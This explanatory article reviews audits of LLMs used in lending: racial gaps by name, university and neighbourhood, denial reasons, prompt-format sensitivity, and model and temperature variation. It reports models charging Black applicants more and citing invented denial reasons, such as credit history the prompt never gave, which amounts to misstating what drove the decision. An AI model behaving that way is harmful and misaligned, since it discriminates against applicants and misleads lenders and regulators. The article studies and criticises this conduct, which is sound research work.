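Cook and Kazinnik signaled race through the applicant's university. Their 197 simulated applicants had attended either Howard University, a historically Black institution in Washington, DC, or Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah, where fewer than 1% of students identify as Black. The rest of the application stayed the same.

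| Model | Rate gap, race stated (basis points) | Rate gap, university (basis points) | Rate changed, race stated (%) | Rate changed, university (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 4 | 22 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 16 | 17 | 14 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 11 |
| Command R | 23 | 12 | 35 | 51 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 12 | 42 | 26 |

*Results with the full financial profile. Positive gaps mean higher rates for Black applicants or Howard graduates.*

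All five models charged Howard graduates higher rates on average, and the typical gap was about half as large as when race was stated. Mistral's average gap was only 1 basis point, yet the university changed the rate for 21 of the 197 applicants. Command R changed its rate for more applicants when given their university than when given their race.

In Cook and Kazinnik's table, only the larger Llama model exceeded the 13.1 basis point gap that Popick found in human lending when given the full profile, although they write that three of the five models did. Three models did exceed 6.5 basis points, Popick's estimate after accounting for borrowers' financial details. That is the better comparison because the two applicants in each pair have identical finances.

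The smaller Llama (42 basis points), Mistral (27) and Command R+ (24) exceeded 13.1 in the short prompt, which gave only a credit score and the university. The larger Llama's gap was 1 basis point, and Command R's was 13 in favour of Howard graduates. For Mistral and Command R+, the gaps were larger than those with stated race in the same prompt (20 and 10), so stating race does not always produce the largest gap.

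However, it's doubtful how much of this concerns race. Nearly all BYU students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so a model might be responding to their reputation for thrift, to Utah, or to something else it associates with each university's graduates. Testing several historically Black universities against several others would help separate these possibilities. Even if religion explained the result, a lender could still face legal trouble, since ECOA also prohibits discrimination by religion.

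### 1,500 pairs and almost no difference

Tripathy and Buckmann got a very different result when they gave Gemma 3 12B their 1,500 pairs of invented applications. Gemma approved 409 (27.27%) of the versions with white-associated names and 407 (27.13%) of those with Black-associated names.

The decision changed with the name in 22 pairs. In 12 of them Gemma approved only the white-associated name, and in 10 only the Black-associated one. McNemar's test, introduced earlier, uses only these 22 pairs. With so few, researchers usually subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which makes the test slightly more cautious:

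(|12 − 10| − 1)² / (12 + 10) = 1 / 22 ≈ 0.05

The test statistic is far below the 3.84 needed for significance (p = 0.83). If each of the 22 changes were equally likely to favour either name, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10, meaning any split other than 11 to 11, would occur 83% of the time.

A high p-value does not by itself show that there is no gap, since a very small study would produce one too. A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well. The estimated gap is

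(12 − 10) / 1,500 = 0.13 percentage points

and its standard error is

√(12 + 10 − (12 − 10)² / 1,500) / 1,500 ≈ 0.31 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.75 points. It excludes the 1.3-point gap that Bowen and colleagues found for names, so the audit was large enough to detect an effect of that size for this model and prompt.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful here. With only 15 names in each group, each name appears in about 100 pairs. If one name made Gemma's responses less favorable, it might do so in many of those pairs, and the 1,500 pairs would then contain less information than 1,500 independent ones.

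Gao and colleagues had a similar problem in their hiring audit because each job advertisement supplied four pairs. They repeatedly resampled whole advertisements instead of single pairs and recalculated the gap each time, and their main conclusions did not change. The equivalent for the mortgage audit would be to resample names. This would have to nearly double the standard error for the interval to reach 1.3 points. That seems unlikely with only 22 changed decisions in total, though we cannot rule it out from the published totals.

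Tripathy and Buckmann also compared the margin M, which measures how close each decision was. After accounting for loan amount, income, location and LTV, they found no significant racial difference in approvals or margins at any credit score level. They report the same result for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B but give no approval rates or counts of changed decisions, so readers can't calculate a similar interval for those models.

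### Why the results differ

The approval results conflict less than they appear to. The approval gap was 1.3 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, with a standard error of 0.5, and 0.13 points for Gemma, with a standard error of 0.31. The difference between the two gaps is about 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.6, which is barely statistically significant even before any allowance for the repeated names. Chance could explain a good part of that difference, but it cannot explain GPT-4 Turbo's interest rate gap of 10 basis points, which is more than eight standard errors from zero.

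Gemma probably detected the race that the names implied. All four models that Morla and colleagues asked could identify race from a name, and Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma's internal activations differed between the two sets of names. But recognising a signal doesn't determine how a model responds to it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* reports that models' responses varied less between groups signalled by the same type of cue than between different types of cue for the same group. A result for names may therefore be a poor guide to results for cities or universities, even in the same model.

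The age of the models probably matters more. GPT-4 Turbo dates from early 2024 and Gemma 3 from 2025. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023 favoured white-associated names by 2.1 percentage points, while each of the thirteen later models either favoured Black-associated names or showed no significant gap. The apparent break between older and newer models depends on that single model from 2023.

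More recent lending audits fit this pattern. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models on consumer credit applications and found no racial gap in approvals. Ratings on a 1-to-5 scale were 0.045 points higher for Black-associated names, but the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Morla and colleagues also found no significant group differences in lending, although they tested only two models on twelve loan profiles.

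Age cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B gives different results in different audits. It favoured Black-associated names by 3.0 points in hiring, showed no gap in mortgage approvals in Tripathy and Buckmann's audit, and charged Howard graduates 4 basis points more. These differences must come from the task, the signal and the outcome.

If newer models do treat names more equally, safety training is a plausible explanation. Audits with Black and white names have been famous for twenty years, so developers know to look for this kind of bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 models it tested devalued text in African American English, and suggests that developers may have overcorrected for names in hiring without removing the dialect penalty. But GPT-4 Turbo also had safety training, so this explanation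 holds only if later training was better or more specific.

This is hard to test with Gemma because the version released before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests and behave acceptably, is not a meaningful baseline for the tuned model. When Tripathy and Buckmann tried that version, it approved every application regardless of risk. They think it simply tended to output the letter A, which is common in ordinary text.

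When Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models an open question about the purpose of a request containing a single application, none of the answers described it as a test of fairness. This is evidence against the possibility that newer models behave well on single applications because they recognise an audit, although the models might have recognised more than they reported. Gemma was not among the models asked.

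The models also had different approval rates in the names experiment, 91% for GPT-4 Turbo and 27% for Gemma. The same proportional change in the odds of approval would produce a larger gap for Gemma, because its approval rate is further from 0% or 100%. At a 91% approval rate, a 1.3-point gap means that a Black-associated name multiplies the odds by about 0.85. At 27%, the same multiplier would produce a gap of about 3 points. The different approval rates therefore make Gemma's result more surprising.

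However, an average approval rate does not show how many applications were borderline. Credit scores went as low as 300, so many of Tripathy and Buckmann's applicants would probably have been rejected under any name. If a name could have affected the decision in only 500 of the 1,500 pairs, the upper limit of 0.75 points for the whole sample would allow a gap of about 2.2 points among those 500. The equal margins make such a gap less likely.

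Restricting Gemma to a single-letter answer also seems to have done little to hide a gap. It prevented refusals, but GPT-4 Turbo answered every stated-race prompt anyway, and it too had to reply without explanation, using only numbers. More importantly, Gemma could answer only A or B, so it couldn't give an interest rate. Bowen and colleagues' city experiment found a significant gap in interest rates but not in approvals, and the university test measured only rates. Tripathy and Buckmann provide good evidence about approvals, but a model that approved Emily and Lakisha equally often and charged Lakisha more would have passed their audit.

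## Neighbourhood and the reasons given for denial

A house's location affects its value, so a lender can hardly leave it out of the file. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether four LLMs treat the same application differently when the house is in a minority neighbourhood. They also asked the models to give reasons for each denial, which the other mortgage audits did not do.

### Moving a denied application across town

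The applications come from the 2023 HMDA records for California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Agarwal and colleagues kept conventional home purchase applications that had gone through automated underwriting software and that the lender had denied, with at least one denial reason code on record.

Every house lies in a census tract, an area that usually has a few thousand residents. The researchers chose applications from tracts where at least 50% of residents were Black, at least 50% were Hispanic or at least 30% were Asian. The matching white tracts had similar relative income and were at least 70% white and less than 20% Hispanic. This gave them 8,373 pairs: 3,744 from Hispanic tracts, 2,446 from Asian tracts and 2,183 from Black tracts.

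Both versions of an application have the same income, loan amount, DTI, LTV, loan purpose and loan type. They differ only in two lines, which give the tract's minority population and its relative income. These might be 88% and 74% in the first version and 19% and 79% in the second.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on finance. All four are open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Agarwal and colleagues set the randomness to zero and could extract a decision from every response. They also tried three anti-bias instructions, but the results below come from the prompt without any of them.

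### Denial rates

The researchers tested the gap separately in each of fifteen groups (three types of tract in each of five states) and corrected for the number of tests.

| Model | Average gap across groups (percentage points) | Average gap across pairs (percentage points) | Groups with a significant gap | Denied, Hispanic tracts in New York (%) | Denied, same applications in white tracts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
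| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 10.4 | 15 | 54.7 | 34.0 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 13 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 3.5 | 11 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

*Positive gaps mean more denials in minority tracts. The average across pairs weights each group's published gap by its number of pairs.*

The paper reports the average across groups, so 44 applications from Black tracts in California count as much as 1,690 from Hispanic tracts there. Weighting by pairs makes the gaps slightly smaller but doesn't change the order of the models.

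Llama's largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York. It denied 204 of the 373 applications in their real neighbourhood and 127 when the researchers moved them to a white one, a gap of 20.6 percentage points. Its gap for Black tracts in Illinois was 15 points (80.0% against 65.0%), but the minority tract raised the odds of denial by almost as much, multiplying them by about 2.2, compared with 2.3 in New York.

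Gaps were generally smaller for Asian tracts than for Black and Hispanic ones. This may be partly because the threshold for Asian tracts was lower, and a tract that is 30% Asian can still be mostly white.

Financial training did not remove the gap. Llama-Open-Finance's average gap was smaller than that of the general model it came from, but still more than twice Qwen's. Mistral's decisions hardly depended on the neighbourhood. Its only significant gaps were for Black tracts in Georgia (1.3 points) and Illinois (2.3 points), so an audit that looked only at approvals would probably have cleared it.

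### More reasons, and different ones

Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons only for applications that a model denied in both versions, so each comparison is between two explanations for turning down the same person. This method leaves out the worst-affected applicants, those whom the model denied only in the minority tract.

Models usually gave more reasons for denial in the minority tract than in the white one. The difference was significant in 14 of the 15 groups for Llama, 13 for Llama-Open-Finance, 12 for Mistral and 8 for Qwen. The only significant difference in the other direction was for Asian tracts in New York under Llama-Open-Finance. Mistral had the largest gap, giving an average of 3.47 reasons for Hispanic tracts in New York and 2.56 for white ones, although its denial rates for the two were identical.

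The extra reasons varied by model.

| Denial reason code | Model and example group | Minority tract (%) | White tract (%) | Groups where the model cited it significantly more for minority tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Llama 3.1 8B, Hispanic tracts in New York | 39.7 | 25.4 | 13 |
| Credit history | Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Black tracts in Georgia | 52.6 | 45.9 | 7 |
| Insufficient cash | Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Hispanic tracts in New York | 35.3 | 18.0 | 8 |
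| Incomplete application | Qwen2.5 7B, Black tracts in Illinois | 78.1 | 66.7 | 9 |
| Other | Mistral 7B, Hispanic tracts in New York | 51.3 | 7.7 | 11 |

*Percentages are shares of the applications that the model denied in both versions.*

The most widespread difference was in how often the models cited collateral. Mistral also cited it more often for minority tracts in 11 groups, and Llama-Open-Finance did so in 6. The LTV, the prompts' only direct measure of collateral, is the same in both versions. An underwriter might reasonably worry that houses in one area are harder to sell, but the prompts contain nothing about local house prices.

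The credit history result is stranger, because the prompt contains no credit information. In Georgia, Llama-Open-Finance cited credit history in 45.9% of denials for white tracts and about 7 percentage points more often for Black tracts. The model's invention of this reason for both groups is a larger problem than the racial difference. Insufficient cash is also an invented reason, since the prompt doesn't mention savings.

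Qwen listed between 4.5 and 6 of the nine possible reasons on average, although its instructions were to choose only those that were a meaningful factor. In five groups it cited the debt-to-income ratio, one of the few reasons the application could support, slightly less often for minority tracts.

The published figures for Hispanic tracts in New York imply that Mistral denied the same 78 applications whether the tract was Hispanic or white. It gave "Other" as a reason for 40 of them in the Hispanic tract and 6 in the white tract. Equal denial rates can therefore hide large differences in the explanations applicants receive, and "Other" is the least useful explanation.

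### Comparison with the lenders' reasons

Since real lenders had denied all these applications, Agarwal and colleagues could compare the models' codes with the ones the lenders had recorded. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of codes on both lists by the number of different codes on either:

J = |lender ∩ model| / |lender ∪ model|

An invented example:

- Lender: debt-to-income ratio, credit history
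- Model: debt-to-income ratio, collateral, other

The lists share one of their four distinct codes, so J = 1/4 = 0.25. J ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The models' averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, so this example is fairly typical.

A model can score low without reasoning badly. The lender had a credit report, bank statements and proof of employment, but the model was given only six facts about the loan and two about the neighbourhood. If the lender denied the loan because of missed credit card payments, the model could match that reason only by guessing. Long lists of reasons also lower the score, which is why Qwen did worst.

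For Mistral and the two Llama models, the reasons matched the lender's slightly worse in the version with the real, minority tract than in the other version, by 0.008 to 0.023 on average, even though the lender had seen the real tract. These differences are small compared with the effect of dropping "other" from the model's list in the example, which would raise J from 0.25 to 0.33. But they indicate that the reasons the models added for minority tracts were mostly ones the lender had not given.

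The models also don't seem to be copying a general habit of lenders. Agarwal and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis analysis of confidential mortgage records from 2018 to 2021. It found that lenders gave insufficient collateral as a reason less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants, which is the opposite of what the models did. Lenders did use "Other" more often for applicants of colour, as Mistral and Qwen did for minority tracts. The comparison is loose, though, because the Minneapolis analysis looked at the race of the applicant rather than the racial makeup of the neighbourhood.

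### What a denial letter must contain

Lenders use the nine codes when they report to the government. A separate rule, Regulation B, governs what they tell applicants. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it denies the loan, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and the lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

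The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons given for denial to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable, but it may not leave out a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

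Several of the models' answers would make poor denial letters by this standard. Qwen's lists are too long, and "Other" with no further detail is too vague. A lender that has enough information to decide is not allowed to give "incomplete application" as the reason for denial. Yet Qwen cited it in most of its denials for Black tracts in Illinois, alongside reasons that imply it had decided on the merits.

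Accuracy is the more serious difficulty. If Llama approves an application in a white tract but denies one with the same finances in a Hispanic tract, the neighbourhood made the difference. An accurate letter would have to give that as the reason, and would probably be evidence of illegal discrimination. A letter that cited the collateral would look ordinary but would be misleading. The lender cannot solve this by changing the letter, because the problem is the decision itself.

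The federal position on AI-generated reasons has become less explicit. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on denial notices for decisions made with complex algorithms. In a second circular, in 2023, it said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate or not specific. A note on the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight* page, which is now archived, goes further and states that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot provide accurate reasons.

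The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day, though the agency said the withdrawals were not necessarily final (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*). Liput (2026) wrote in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the agency issued a new circular on the subject in May 2026, but no official text or law firm's account seems to confirm this.

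The duty to give reasons for a denial does not depend on any circular. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the April 2026 changes to Regulation B left the section on denial notices unchanged. A lender that uses an LLM must therefore still give specific and accurate reasons, but with less official advice on how to do so. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in underwriting, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is giving bank examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

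The same rule change also affects the neighbourhood audit more directly. When a neutral criterion acts as a proxy for a protected trait, the rule's new official interpretation covers it only if someone designed or applied it with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by that trait, as NCLC explains. A lender could argue that it never intended a postcode to work that way, but that argument would be much harder to make about a prompt line that gives the minority share of the population, which is hardly a neutral criterion.

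### Does the stated reason show what drove the decision?

With a traditional scorecard, a lender can work out the reasons for a denial from the score. One method in the official interpretation is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed. An LLM does not assign points to each factor. It can generate a list of reasons, but the list may not describe how the model reached its decision.

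Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually influenced the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) represents the two outputs like this:

Y = f(X, U_Y)

Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

X is the prompt, Y the decision and Z the explanation. U_Y and U_Z stand for everything else that affects the decision and the explanation, respectively, such as patterns in the training data. The explanation depends on a decision that already exists, which fits the mortgage prompt well because Agarwal and colleagues had the models write the decision on the first line and the reasons on the second. The written reasons cannot have caused the decision, though both may come from the same internal process.

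Nobody can determine that process from the text, so the paper proposes a test that uses only the outputs. The tester changes one detail of the prompt and, if the decision changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions that detail.

Models in the mortgage audit had almost no chance of passing such a test, because none of the nine codes refers explicitly to the neighbourhood. A model whose decision changed with the tract had to cite something else, unless "Other" is taken to cover the neighbourhood. Mistral's "Other" was probably not a reference to the neighbourhood, since its New York decisions were the same in both tracts.

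Other experiments suggest that explanations contain some information about how a model will behave. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers asked one set of models to predict another model's answers, with and without that model's explanations. The explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so a predictor that was right 70% of the time without the explanation would be right about 80% of the time with it. That is useful, but a lender would still be wrong fairly often about what the model would do with a slightly different application.

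Small models seem to be worse at explaining their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose 12 points with each doubling of model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also found that weak models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest level of ability, extra size no longer reliably helped. The two papers measure different things and neither tested mortgage decisions, but both give reason to expect better explanations from a leading model than from the four in this audit.

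*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical about explanations from models of any size. It argues that LLMs have no access to the processes that produce their outputs, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision. The second point could well matter here, since the mortgage prompt lists nine reasons to deny a loan and none to approve it. The paper also objects that faithfulness tests assume a model gives the same answer each time. That is less of a concern in this audit because the randomness was set to zero.

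The invented credit problems can be identified without an elaborate test. A model that was given no credit history cannot have used it, so a denial letter citing it would be inaccurate. If the model instead inferred the applicant's credit from the neighbourhood, the letter would present that inference as a fact about the applicant.

### How far the result carries

The denial gaps in this audit are large compared with those in most others, and several features of the design probably contributed.

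Lenders had denied every application in the sample, so the share of borderline files was probably higher, and the average gap larger, than among applicants in general. Every application also came from a minority tract and was moved to a white one, so the white version was always the artificial one. Moving denied applications from white tracts to minority tracts would show whether the effect is symmetrical.

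The models also had no credit score, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood as a result. Cook and Kazinnik's university test offers some support for this. In that test, the same small Llama and the same version of Mistral had much smaller gaps with the full financial profile than with the short prompt. The gaps grew for the larger Llama, so more information does not always reduce them.

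The application never states the applicant's race, and Agarwal and colleagues describe the neighbourhood as a proxy for it. But the prompt lists the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents among the underwriting facts, which comes closer to stating race than a name or an address does. A sensible lender would not include it. The audit shows how these models use the percentage when it is given, but an audit with street addresses would be needed to show whether they can infer it.

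Tract income also differed slightly within each pair, and the prompt included it. If the white tracts tended to be richer, even by a few points, some of the gap could be a response to income. The incomes are close enough that this is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, but it could matter for Qwen's smaller gaps. Changing only the minority share would have ruled out this explanation.

The last problem is the prompt format. Developers train a chat model on conversations in a particular format, with markers that show where the instructions end and the answer begins. Agarwal and colleagues used one format for all four models, and it was not the one that Llama, Mistral or Qwen had learned. The models still followed the task, but they might have decided differently in their own formats. The researchers list a rerun first among their future work, and it would take little effort.

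These choices may help explain why Llama 3.1 8B has an average gap of 12 points here, whereas Tripathy and Buckmann found no significant gap between Black and white names in the same model. Their applications were invented, included a credit score and did not give the minority share of a neighbourhood. The two audits differ in how they signal race, in their samples and in the information they give the model, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Replacing the two neighbourhood lines in the HMDA applications with names would be a good way to start separating these effects.

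## Changes of wording, format and repetition

A lender could also get different answers for the same application if an engineer rearranged the prompt, added a line about the model's role or ran the model again.

### One applicant in seven formats

Lenders usually store applications as rows in a table. Azime and colleagues compared seven ways of turning a row into text, five of which look like this for an invented applicant:

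| Format | Text given to the model |
|---|---|
| JSON | {age: 45, sex: male, loan duration: 24 months, purpose: car} |
| List | The same items, one per line |
| Text | The age is 45. The sex is male. The loan duration is 24 months. The purpose is car. |
| GReaT | age is 45, sex is male, loan duration is 24 months, loan purpose is car |
| LIFT | A 45-year-old man wants a 24-month loan to buy a car. |

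The other two were HTML and LaTeX, which are codes for laying out tables. All seven contain the same facts.

The researchers tested ten open-weight models. Eight were versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, with and without instruction tuning, and two were FinMA models, which have extra training on financial tasks. Each model predicted whether an applicant would repay. The researchers wrote the instruction in three ways and averaged the results.

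The three datasets are labeled Ghana, Germany and United States, but two of them are questionable. The paper's summary lists 614 applications with 13 columns for Ghana and 1,451 with 18 for the US. These entries appear to be swapped, since the detailed column lists show 13 columns for the US and 17 for Ghana. The only source cited for the US data is a page on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website, and none of the columns is specific to the United States. The Ghanaian data record whether the lender granted the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. They also include the share of the requested amount that the lender granted, which would reveal the answer if it appeared in the prompt. The results are therefore better evidence about formats than about lending in the three countries.

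Azime and colleagues measure performance with the F1 score. For each class of applicant (good or bad), it combines precision, the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right, with recall, the share of that class that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They then average the two F1 scores, weighted by the size of each class. A perfect model scores 1, but a useless one can still do fairly well. If 70% of applicants are good, a model that approves everyone scores 0.82 on the good class and 0 on the bad one, for a weighted average of 0.58.

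With JSON, most of the LLMs did no better than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. Seven models slightly beat such rules on the US data, but none did on the German data. Changing the format helped some models and not others. On the Ghanaian data, the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B with GReaT and Llama 3 70B with LIFT did best. The FinMA models did best on the German data with List and Text. On the US data, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B led in every format except LIFT. Natural sentences were not reliably better than a list, so a lender can't solve the problem by choosing the format that reads best.

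The wording of the instruction also affected the results, mainly on the German data. The three versions asked for the same judgement but differed in details such as whether they called the model a "financial assessment specialist" or an "expert LLM".

Adding worked examples to the prompt helped more consistently. Azime and colleagues gave the models two, four, six or eight past applications with their outcomes, half from men and half from women. This raised F1 scores by 4.9% to 59.6% compared with no examples. Most of the gain came from the first two examples. The differences between formats were modest once the prompt contained examples.

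The effect on gender fairness is much less clear. The researchers report that GReaT and LIFT tended to widen gender gaps, and that eight examples produced gaps of more than 10 percentage points for some formats on the Ghanaian data. These gaps are in equality of opportunity, which compares approval rates among good borrowers only. Their results for JSON without examples show why such figures need caution:

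| Model | Germany | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA-7B-full | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | −2 | 2 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same answer for everybody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random guessing | 38 | −3 | 35 |

*Gaps in equality of opportunity, in percentage points. Positive gaps are to the disadvantage of women.*

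Random guessing has the largest gaps in the table, although it ignores the applicant's sex, so those gaps must come from chance or a mistake in the calculation. Each test set was only a fifth of its dataset, or about 120 to 290 applicants, and only a small share of them were women who would repay. A 17-point gap for Gemma is therefore weak evidence of bias. The zeros for Llama 3 8B don't show that it is fair either, because a model that approves or denies everyone also gets zero, and these models often did that.

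Azime and colleagues also estimated which parts of the prompt influenced the answer. On the US data, the loan's identification number had a large influence. They call this analysis inconclusive, and it covered only some of the models. But if the finding is right, giving an application a new identification number could change the decision. Lenders can avoid this by leaving the number out of the prompt.

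The paper reports scores for whole datasets, so it doesn't show how many individual decisions changed with the format. Other research suggests that averages can be steadier than individual results. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) used six prompt formats to test how positive or negative background material affects LLM decisions. On average, negative material made the models more cautious in every format. For Gemma, however, the effect reversed direction between some formats, and swapping the order of the possible answers changed the size of the average effect.

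*EconEvals* (2025) found much less sensitivity. It gave six large models 36 versions of a prompt, with different human names, to measure how patient their economic choices were. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in scores, and the version of the prompt had no significant effect. This is some evidence that leading models are less sensitive to such changes than the small models in most lending audits. But the test compared overall scores, which could stay the same even if individual answers changed in opposite directions.

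### A quick quote and a full application

Cook and Kazinnik described the same 197 simulated applicants in two ways. The short prompt, which represented a request for a quick quote, said that a Black or white man had walked into a bank to get a loan and gave his credit score. The full profile, which represented a mortgage application, added his income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and debt-to-income ratio.

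| Model | Rate gap, short prompt (basis points) | Rate gap, full profile (basis points) | Rate changed, short prompt (%) | Rate changed, full profile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 36 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 | 17 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 51 | 23 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 89 | 35 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 54 | 42 |

*Race stated in both prompts. Positive gaps mean higher rates for Black applicants.*

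Command R favoured Black applicants by almost a percentage point when the prompt gave only their credit score, but charged them 23 basis points more when it gave the full profile. A lender that audited the model with only the short prompt would have concluded that it disadvantaged other applicants rather than Black applicants.

The other models' results change less between prompts, but choosing between these models is just as hard because their ranking depends on the prompt. On the short prompt, Command R+ has the smallest gap and Llama 3.1 8B has the largest gap against Black applicants. On the full profile, Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest gap of all.

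When the models had more financial information to use, the share of applicants whose rate changed with race fell for four of the five, as one might expect. The average size of the racial gap in rates, ignoring its direction, also fell, from 40 to 18 basis points, but the gap grew for Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+.

Besides giving more information, the full prompt says the loan is a mortgage, uses a list instead of a sentence and doesn't mention that the applicant is a man. Any of these differences could have contributed to Command R's reversal. Adding the financial details one at a time to an otherwise fixed prompt would show which change mattered.

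### The loan officer's race

Most of these audits tell the model to act as a loan officer or an underwriter. Cook and Kazinnik also specified the officer's race, telling the model that it was a white, Black or Latino loan officer. They followed research on human lenders, which found that minority applicants were less likely to complete an application and get approved with a white loan officer. The difference was smaller with a minority officer.

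These are the results for Mistral, alongside its gaps from the earlier experiments that didn't give the officer's race:

| Prompt | Officer's race not given | White officer | Black officer | Latino officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, race stated | 20 | 31 | −37 | 1 |
| Short, university | 27 | 21 | 11 | 16 |
| Full profile, race stated | 14 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Full profile, university | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

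*Rate gaps in basis points. Positive gaps mean higher rates for Black applicants or Howard graduates.*

When the short prompt stated the applicant's race, the model charged Black applicants higher rates than white applicants if it was playing a white loan officer, and did the opposite if it was playing a Black one. Most of the reversal came from white applicants' rates, which averaged 4.52% with a white officer and 4.98% with a Black one. The model may be reproducing a pattern in its training text of people favouring their own group.

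The role mattered much less with a full profile. All three officers charged Black applicants more when race was stated, by 7 to 14 basis points, and the differences nearly vanished when the university was the only signal of race. Cook and Kazinnik conclude that the officer's race significantly affects loan terms in their experiment. The short-prompt results support this, but they report no margin of error for the full profile, where a few applicants could account for a difference of 7 basis points.

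Dividing the work between several roles is a more realistic risk than telling a model that it is white. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, tested this with 32 real applications for home equity credit, of which an earlier scoring formula had approved 10, denied 12 and referred 10 for further review. A single call to Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, approved all 32. Han then arranged the same model as a chain of ten agents. The first few read the application, later ones read only the reports from those first few, and the last one decided. The chain approved 2, denied 15 and referred 15.

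The temperature was zero both times, so randomness can't explain the difference. The chain also made the model process far more text, and the roles Han chose may have made it more cautious. The arrangement of the software largely determined the outcome, and an applicant would know nothing about it.

### Switching to another model

Bowen and colleagues gave eight models the same 1,000 loan applications, and approval rates across applicants of all races differed widely between models. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 58% of the applications and Llama 3 8B approved all of them, so these two models disagreed on 42%. GPT-4 Turbo approved 91%, close to the 92% that real lenders had approved.

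Interest rates also varied between models. The average for white applicants ranged from 4.17% with Llama 3 70B to 5.54% with Claude 3 Opus. On a $320,000 loan over thirty years, the difference is about $266 a month, far more than the racial gap in any of the eight models.

Replacing one model with another therefore changes the lender's credit policy, even if nobody edits the prompt. The racial gaps are still just as serious, because a lender that charges everyone too much will lose customers to its competitors, but one that overcharges only Black applicants may not notice.

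A new release can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Han gave 32 invented financial cases, eight of them about credit, to four successive versions of Claude Opus released over 185 days. The second version's usual answer matched the first's in every case. The third and fourth each differed from the first in three cases, always towards the more cautious option. Those cases were different for the two versions, so a lender that tested one upgrade couldn't have assumed that the next would affect the same customers.

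### Running the same application twice

An LLM can also give two answers to exactly the same prompt, because at any temperature above zero it chooses each word through what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random draw. If the only possible answers are approve and deny, the chance of approval is

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−M/T))

where M is the margin between the two logits, introduced earlier, and T is the temperature. With a margin of 1, the model approves in 73% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in 97% at a temperature of 0.3. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance approaches 100%.

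Almost every audit in this field sets the temperature to zero, which is sensible for comparing pairs but hides how close each decision was. If one applicant has a margin of 6 and another has a margin of 0.1, the model approves both every time at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it would deny the first in about 1 run in 400 and the second in almost half of runs. The second applicant is borderline at either setting, and a slightly different prompt could easily turn the approval into a denial.

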